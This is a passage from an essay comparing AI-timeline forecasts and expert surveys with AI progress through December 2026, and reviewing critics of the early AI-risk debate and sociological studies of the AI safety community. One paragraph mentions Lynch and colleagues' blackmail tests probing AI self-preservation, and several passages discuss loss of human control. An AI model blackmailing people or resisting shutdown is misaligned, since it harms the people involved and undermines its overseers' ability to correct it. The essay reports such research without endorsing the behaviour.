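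The calculations add further uncertainty. Each respondent gives only three points, so analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then combine thousands of curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

Answers about an intelligence explosion changed much less than the predicted dates for human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was a 41–60% chance that this argument was broadly correct.

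### The newest survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, gave a median date of 2047.

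Multiplying by the 80% gives a chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance passes 50% only in about 2057. Drawing a straight line between the medians in Müller and Bostrom's survey gives about 48% by 2039. Experts in 2026 thus seem to have been far more cautious than those of 2013, despite the enormous progress in between. The main reason is probably that they were forecasting AI that beats the best tenth of professionals in every office job, which is much harder than the 2013 standard of matching a typical worker in most professions.

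They were also too cautious about the near future. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a score of 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The actual score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

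That last figure comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who had argued for early dates, predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

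These errors do not show that early dates for AGI are correct. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later had predicted 2025 about equally well. Much of their disagreement is about what happens after a machine passes the tests.

### What the six have said since 2023

Language models changed the tone of the six more than they changed their published numbers. In 2010, Chalmers said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. In "Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?" (2023), he treated it as an open possibility within one decade, though he gave no new date, and wrote that serious candidates for machine consciousness might exist by then even if human-level AI did not. Bostrom has said in interviews since 2024 that nobody can any longer rule out superintelligence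 within a year or two, which is compatible with his older estimate for 2033.

Tegmark helped write a definition instead of a forecast. "A Definition of AGI" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues, uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to compare machines with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released two years later, scored a little under 60%. GPT-5 did very well on mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

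Legg repeated his old forecast in December 2025. According to Frontier Voices, he expected "minimal AGI" in one to five years, probably in about two, meaning an AI that no longer fails at mental tasks in ways that would be surprising in a person. He expected "full AGI", which would cover everything human minds can do, including inventing new physics, to come later. His consistency is impressive, but "minimal AGI" is an easier target than some meanings of "human-level". He could therefore be right about 2028 on one reading of his 2011 forecast and wrong on another.

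### The forecasts against December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and a computer has checked every step. Todd reports that more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey in December 2024, and their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this rank was about 2054, about 28 years too late. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, but their help probably does not account for the whole 28 years.

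The proof is weaker evidence about human-level AI in general, because no average person could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a machine that can might still be unable to run a small business. A better test of breadth is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The index bears directly on Müller and Bostrom's standard of "most human professions". The best public model still falls short of that standard, since it fails on more than half of the projects and the index leaves out physical work, but AI agents have come most of the way in 13 months.

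Epoch AI set a higher standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), using tasks from its own research. None of six recent models did any of the tasks as well as Epoch AI expects of its employees. The models often settled for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. The models' failure to meet Epoch AI's standard counts strongly against the claim that AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense already exists. It counts much less against human-level AI in Chalmers's sense, which compares AI with the average human rather than with Epoch AI's researchers.

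Whether human-level AI has arrived depends on the definition, as Kruel's interviews illustrate. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) describes the usual question as asking for AI roughly as good as humans, "or better, perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. The systems of December 2026 have a good claim to meet this description. If they do, human-level AI arrived about nine years before the median date for a 50% chance, and well within the three decades in which Chalmers did not expect it. If a machine must also handle ordinary professional work as reliably as a competent person, human-level AI has not arrived, and Chalmers' expectation still holds.

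Most of the other forecasts remain untested. Schmidhuber thought a machine would likely go from human level to massively superhuman in hours or days. None has done so, though Anthropic's models may be improving about twice as fast as before. Hutter's forecast of a singularity runs until 2100, and Russell's eighty-year forecast also runs until the end of the century. Bostrom's estimate for 2033 will be hard to prove wrong, because a probability a little under 50% is consistent with either outcome.

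Legg's forecast is the next to come due. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028, compared with about 23% on a straight line between Müller and Bostrom's medians. If human-level AI on some agreed definition exists by then, that would be evidence in his favour, but only by about two to one. Some forecasters now expect even faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that in 2027 companies will probably have AI that does research better than the best human teams, unless they deliberately slow down.

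## Whether the discussion was premature, and whose it was

Most AI researchers of the 2010s thought human-level AI was at least decades away. Some argued that it was therefore too distant to study usefully, and that the experts were not worried about it. They objected more to holding the discussion at all than to particular premises of Chalmers, Bostrom or Russell. Other critics complained that the discussion drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, or that the wrong people were leading it.

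### Overpopulation on Mars

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in a 2011 article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain by 2045, Kurzweil's date, would require neuroscience to speed up enormously. They expected it to slow down instead, because scientists need more specialised knowledge the further they get into a complex natural system. *Existential risk from AI*, a set of online notes, quotes their conclusion that a singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming".

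This was a good argument against expecting a simulated brain soon. But the leading AI companies built their systems from scratch, without a detailed understanding of the brain, so the slow pace of neuroscience did not hold them back.

Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He used the Roomba as an example. It slows down before it reaches an obstacle and circles wherever its sensors pick up dirt, but it treats a person like any other obstacle and has no concept of a house. He argued that deep learning could label pictures of cats without giving a machine any idea of what a cat is, or any goals. Brooks did not expect faster computers to supply that understanding or those goals. People had been building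 winged aircraft for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, and that took new mathematics as well as better computers. He thought AI might, with spectacular luck, have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

Brooks also cited Armstrong and Sotala's study of old predictions to show that everyone who predicts a date for human-level AI is guessing, and he called its time scale "a completely open question". This undermines his own estimate of "a few hundred years", which must also be a guess. He mainly attacked the idea of a machine that intends harm, but Russell's argument requires only a capable machine with the wrong objective.

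Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most famous version of the objection in 2015. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day suffer terribly there, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. As evidence, he pointed to translation programs, which had processed almost every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction as much, and he concluded that humans must learn in a very different way. The Future of Life Institute reported that he repeated the comparison at a machine-learning symposium that December, with Alpha Centauri in place of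 Mars.

Others thought the technology was distant because hardly anyone was trying to build it. Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that companies had little incentive to work on general intelligence. This was a reasonable description of the industry at the time, but incentives can change much faster than science. OpenAI's founders announced their well-funded laboratory in the same month as Ng's remark about Alpha Centauri.

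Bostrom and Muehlhauser had replied to this sort of objection in December 2014, writing for the World Economic Forum that making such machines safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change. If that work started in 2014 and took 30 years, it would end in 2044. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, so on that estimate the machines would more likely than not arrive before the work was finished. Someone sure that they were 200 years away could safely wait, but Brooks and Ng had no method that could justify such certainty.

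This reply does not address Ng's other point, that nobody knew how to do useful work on the problem. He was partly right. The proofs about AIXI, Gödel machines and off switches have had little direct use in making language models safe, because language models don't work like the agents in the proofs. But Christiano and colleagues published their widely used method for learning from human preferences only two years after the Mars comparison. Later researchers also learned from the early theory what to look for. In their blackmail tests, Lynch and colleagues were checking for the self-preservation that Omohundro had predicted.

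### What the experts had said

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, used a poll to argue that experts did not share Bostrom's worry. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%.

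| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

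Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the poll had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's headline implied that he was unworried, although he was one of the best-known people raising concerns. They added that, by the same logic, nobody should worry about climate change. Müller and Bostrom did ask the most-cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of the small group who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

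Etzioni's question also gave people no way to express uncertainty. A researcher who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and expected it to be a catastrophe would probably choose "more than 25 years", and so would one who saw a 1% chance and expected it to be harmless.

Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, was not a neutral judge, because he was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which mentioned this when it announced the reply. But he and Russell were right about the wording, and Etzioni did not defend it. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said "time will tell" about the remaining differences.

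The poll is still useful evidence about dates. None of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right, since no system met Bostrom's definition in March 2026. The 20 who answered "never" disagreed with Bostrom much more deeply than the 54 who thought it would take longer than 25 years.

A year before the poll, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had collected statements by AI researchers to answer journalists who kept quoting the same few sceptics. His Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists ten living researchers, including Russell, Hutter, Schmidhuber and Legg, along with Turing and Good. One of the ten, David McAllester, had led the discussion of long-term control at the AAAI's 2009 meeting and thought it prudent to consider how to make AI friendly. He recalled that when people asked John McCarthy how long human-level AI would take,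 McCarthy said between five and five hundred years. Another, the robot-vision researcher Andrew Davison, had taken the singularity seriously since 2006, but wrote that saying so meant "going out on a limb" among scientists.

Because Alexander was looking for distinguished AI researchers who took the subject seriously, his list shows that some did, but not how many. It also mixes people who feared superhuman machines with people who welcomed them, such as Moravec, who regarded robots as humanity's rightful heirs. One reader objected that people who believe in thinking machines are more likely to study AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars may be more likely to become astronomers. Alexander answered that critics could not dismiss both outsiders as ignorant and insiders as biased, because that would leave nobody to trust.

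Alexander claimed that the sceptics and the worriers hardly disagreed, since both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, but no panic and no ban on research. Yann LeCun, the most prominent sceptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant danger called for thought and precautionary measures, though he believed there was plenty of time. Horvitz doubted that the assistants he was building could turn into something that took over the world, and compared this to a kite evolving into a Boeing 747, but he thought the stakes justified some work in advance. Alexander thought the real dispute was about when to start preparing, which depended on whether machines might improve too suddenly for people to react.

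This was a fair description of 2015, when nearly everyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's letter, but it no longer holds. Russell and Tegmark now want a ban on superintelligence, which Alexander had said neither side was asking for.

Most AI researchers still do not rank extinction as their main concern. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 of them, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the results suggest they are not concerned about it in the way that headlines imply. This is compatible with the surveys in which many researchers give a modest probability to disaster, because a person can give disaster, say, a 5% chance and still worry more about other things.

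### Harm in the present

In a 2016 *New York Times* article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of technology, argued that worry about superintelligence distracted from existing problems. For example, Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas, and a program that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending had wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Crawford noted that the most vocal people on superintelligence were rich white men, who perhaps had less to fear from such programs than other people.

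Ng similarly complained that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the displacement of workers, which he considered a much more serious issue (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

Later critics widened the charge. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) accuses existential risk researchers of preferring speculation to disasters for which there is plenty of evidence. Grba also complains that Russell treats human interests as universal and free of conflict, and that Tegmark admits people's goals differ but avoids discussing who has power now. The criticism of Tegmark has some force. The criticism of Russell is mostly wrong, because *Human Compatible* discusses at length what a machine should do when people want incompatible things, and its main example of a harmful objective is social media software already in use.

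Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, are more concerned with responsibility. They analysed 31 texts by well-known commentators on technology, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts for AI and ten by people who expected disaster. Both groups, they found, tended to describe AI as an agent that acts by itself, which hides the people who decide to build and sell it. Both also tended to describe its arrival as a matter of time, which leaves voters little to decide. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues chose the texts for their influence, so the sample does not show how common these habits are. But at least two of the six wrote in similar ways. Hutter wrote that people would ultimately lose control, and Schmidhuber that nobody could stop the development of AI.

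Critics seldom offered evidence for their claim that the discussion displaced concern about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in "Existential risk narratives about artificial intelligence do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). In three experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, they showed participants news headlines about AI catastrophes, about present problems such as bias, or about benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the present problems. The experiments tested ordinary readers just after they saw a headline, so the result does not rule out distraction among politicians and funders, who have limited time and money.

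Money is a harder case for defenders of the discussion, because a grant spent on one problem can't be spent on another. Philanthropists paid for most early research on AI safety, largely because they feared human extinction, and they would probably not have funded research on biased court software instead. But *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding, finds that government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023. Governments could spend that money on many other things, so Crawford's objection is stronger now than when she made it.

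The charge of distraction cannot show that the danger is unreal. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) treats it as one of several arguments that critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made mainly in the popular media, and that philosophers had seldom examined closely. The charge depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, since a serious chance would justify taking attention from other problems and a negligible one would justify no attention at all. Some supporters of the charge wanted people to stop discussing that likelihood.

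### Whose discussion it was

Brooks had complained in 2014 that the people spreading alarm were "in tech but not AI". Galanos (2019), a sociologist of technology, examined this complaint in *Exploring expanding expertise*, drawing on research about how people acquire and use the status of an expert. Galanos used a chronology to trace how public warnings about AI by famous scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018 influenced policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. The paper calls these commentators "expanding experts" because they had earned their authority in one field and were using it in another. Galanos found that experts on AI were largely absent from the debate and recommended bringing them into policymaking.

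In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos named Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as people who popularised doom scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming. This is convincing as an account of the newspaper coverage. For example, Russell co-wrote the 2014 article in The Independent, but people remember it as Hawking's.

It describes the academic discussion poorly. Russell, Hutter and Schmidhuber had all spent their careers in AI. Jan Leike, then a doctoral student of Hutter's, wrote in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that serious researchers had avoided human-level AI for decades and that "crackpots" had taken their place. He named ten well-known scientists who had recently taken the subject up again. Five (Hutter, Schmidhuber, Russell, Murray Shanahan and Toby Walsh) were AI researchers.

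Galanos has a better case if the question is who warned the public. Walsh doubted that a singularity would ever come. Hutter expected people to lose control but did not campaign to prevent it. Schmidhuber once wrote on Reddit that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable", but mostly reassured people. Of the three AI researchers among the six, only Russell made warning the public a large part of his work. The other leading campaigners were Bostrom, a philosopher, and Tegmark, a physicist.

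The subject also requires expertise beyond AI. Programmers know what current systems can do, but whether intelligence brings good values is a question for philosophers, and what happens to wages is a question for economists. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts made similar predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Outsiders should be corrected when they misdescribe how AI works, but being unable to program doesn't make their arguments about goals any worse.

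David Krueger, who entered machine learning because of the deep learning boom, describes in his newsletter *The Real AI* how his colleagues reacted to Russell. Krueger had hoped that the support of such an eminent computer scientist would end the claim that no serious person was worried. Instead, people around him dismissed Russell as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before modern machine learning. In Krueger's account, they raised the standard for relevant expertise as soon as an expert disagreed with them. The three best-known pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, all played down the danger.

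By 2016 researchers were more polite about AI safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference had made it a legitimate speciality. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said this was cool and then described their work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult. These are one man's memories, about ten years later, and he was already convinced of the danger. But they help to explain how so many researchers could sign a letter in favour of safety research while so few took it up.

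Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the people who did take it up. In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), they describe a community that grew from the early 2000s around several connected ideas. These included effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that held the community together and spread its ideas:

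- Web forums and career advice brought in new members and directed them to jobs.
- Forecasts of AI progress gave them a shared sense of urgency.
- Research papers, many of which circulated on the same forums, turned their concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions paid newcomers to work on those problems.

The study illustrates the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then takes a job at a company that builds language models. In 2022 a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into this network. His company went bankrupt that November, but the network survived. According to an abstract from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, members now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, so they will continue to influence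 the worldwide debate. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses the study to explain the culture behind much current research and policymaking.

People usually learn true beliefs from books, friends and clubs too, so this doesn't show that the community is wrong, but it does make the community's agreement weaker evidence. If a hundred people reached the same conclusion separately, that would be strong evidence, but if they all read the same book and each other's forum posts, it is closer to one opinion repeated a hundred times. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that by building an intellectual world outside the universities, these researchers escaped some of academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths. Bostrom and Tegmark were close to this community and helped create it. Chalmers, Hutter and Schmidhuber reached their views largely through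 their own work, although Chalmers first presented his argument at the futurists' summit.

### Who changed their minds

The most important converts were Hinton and Bengio. Hinton, whose group at Toronto had started the deep learning boom, told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he no longer believed machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. Krueger recalls that Bengio had earlier gone from calling the worry nonsense to calling it valid but not pressing. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* notes that both men stated their concern publicly in 2023 and that a backlash followed. Critics could no longer say that the alarm came only from people who didn't understand AI. That year, the president of the European Commission warned the European Parliament about extinction, repeating a statement that Hinton and Bengio had signed. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil,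 2026) cites her speech in a review of the unstated assumptions behind such warnings, so the experts' support has not ended the criticism.

LeCun had accepted the need for precautions in 2015, but in 2023 The Living Library quoted him as calling the predictions of doom "preposterously ridiculous". In the same article Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said there was no more evidence for existential risk than there had been in 1950. Ng kept to his view. He told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models.

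Other sceptics mainly doubt the dates. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that deep learning alone will not produce general intelligence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and noted that Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton had begun to express doubts of their own. Sutton was one of the ten researchers on Alexander's list, so a person can expect superhuman machines and still doubt the present way of building them. Marcus also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, because he thought unreliable AI could be dangerous without being very intelligent.

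Brooks has not changed his mind either. In August 2026, he argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make wildly wrong predictions because they confuse different stages of progress, and that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on an idea nobody has had yet. It is less reassuring about neural networks, because their basic methods were already about 25 years old when Brooks told everyone to relax.

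Brooks has at least made his scepticism testable. In 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviewed in the summer of 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He still expects no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and none before 2050 that understands its own existence or understands humans as well as a six-year-old does. His best evidence is that no laboratory has shown a robot that can find its way around an ordinary cluttered home, and that no robot can reliably help an old person out of bed. He applies his predictions less strictly when a machine seems to arrive early. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but Brooks says they are not what the companies promised, because people can still give the cars instructions remotely.
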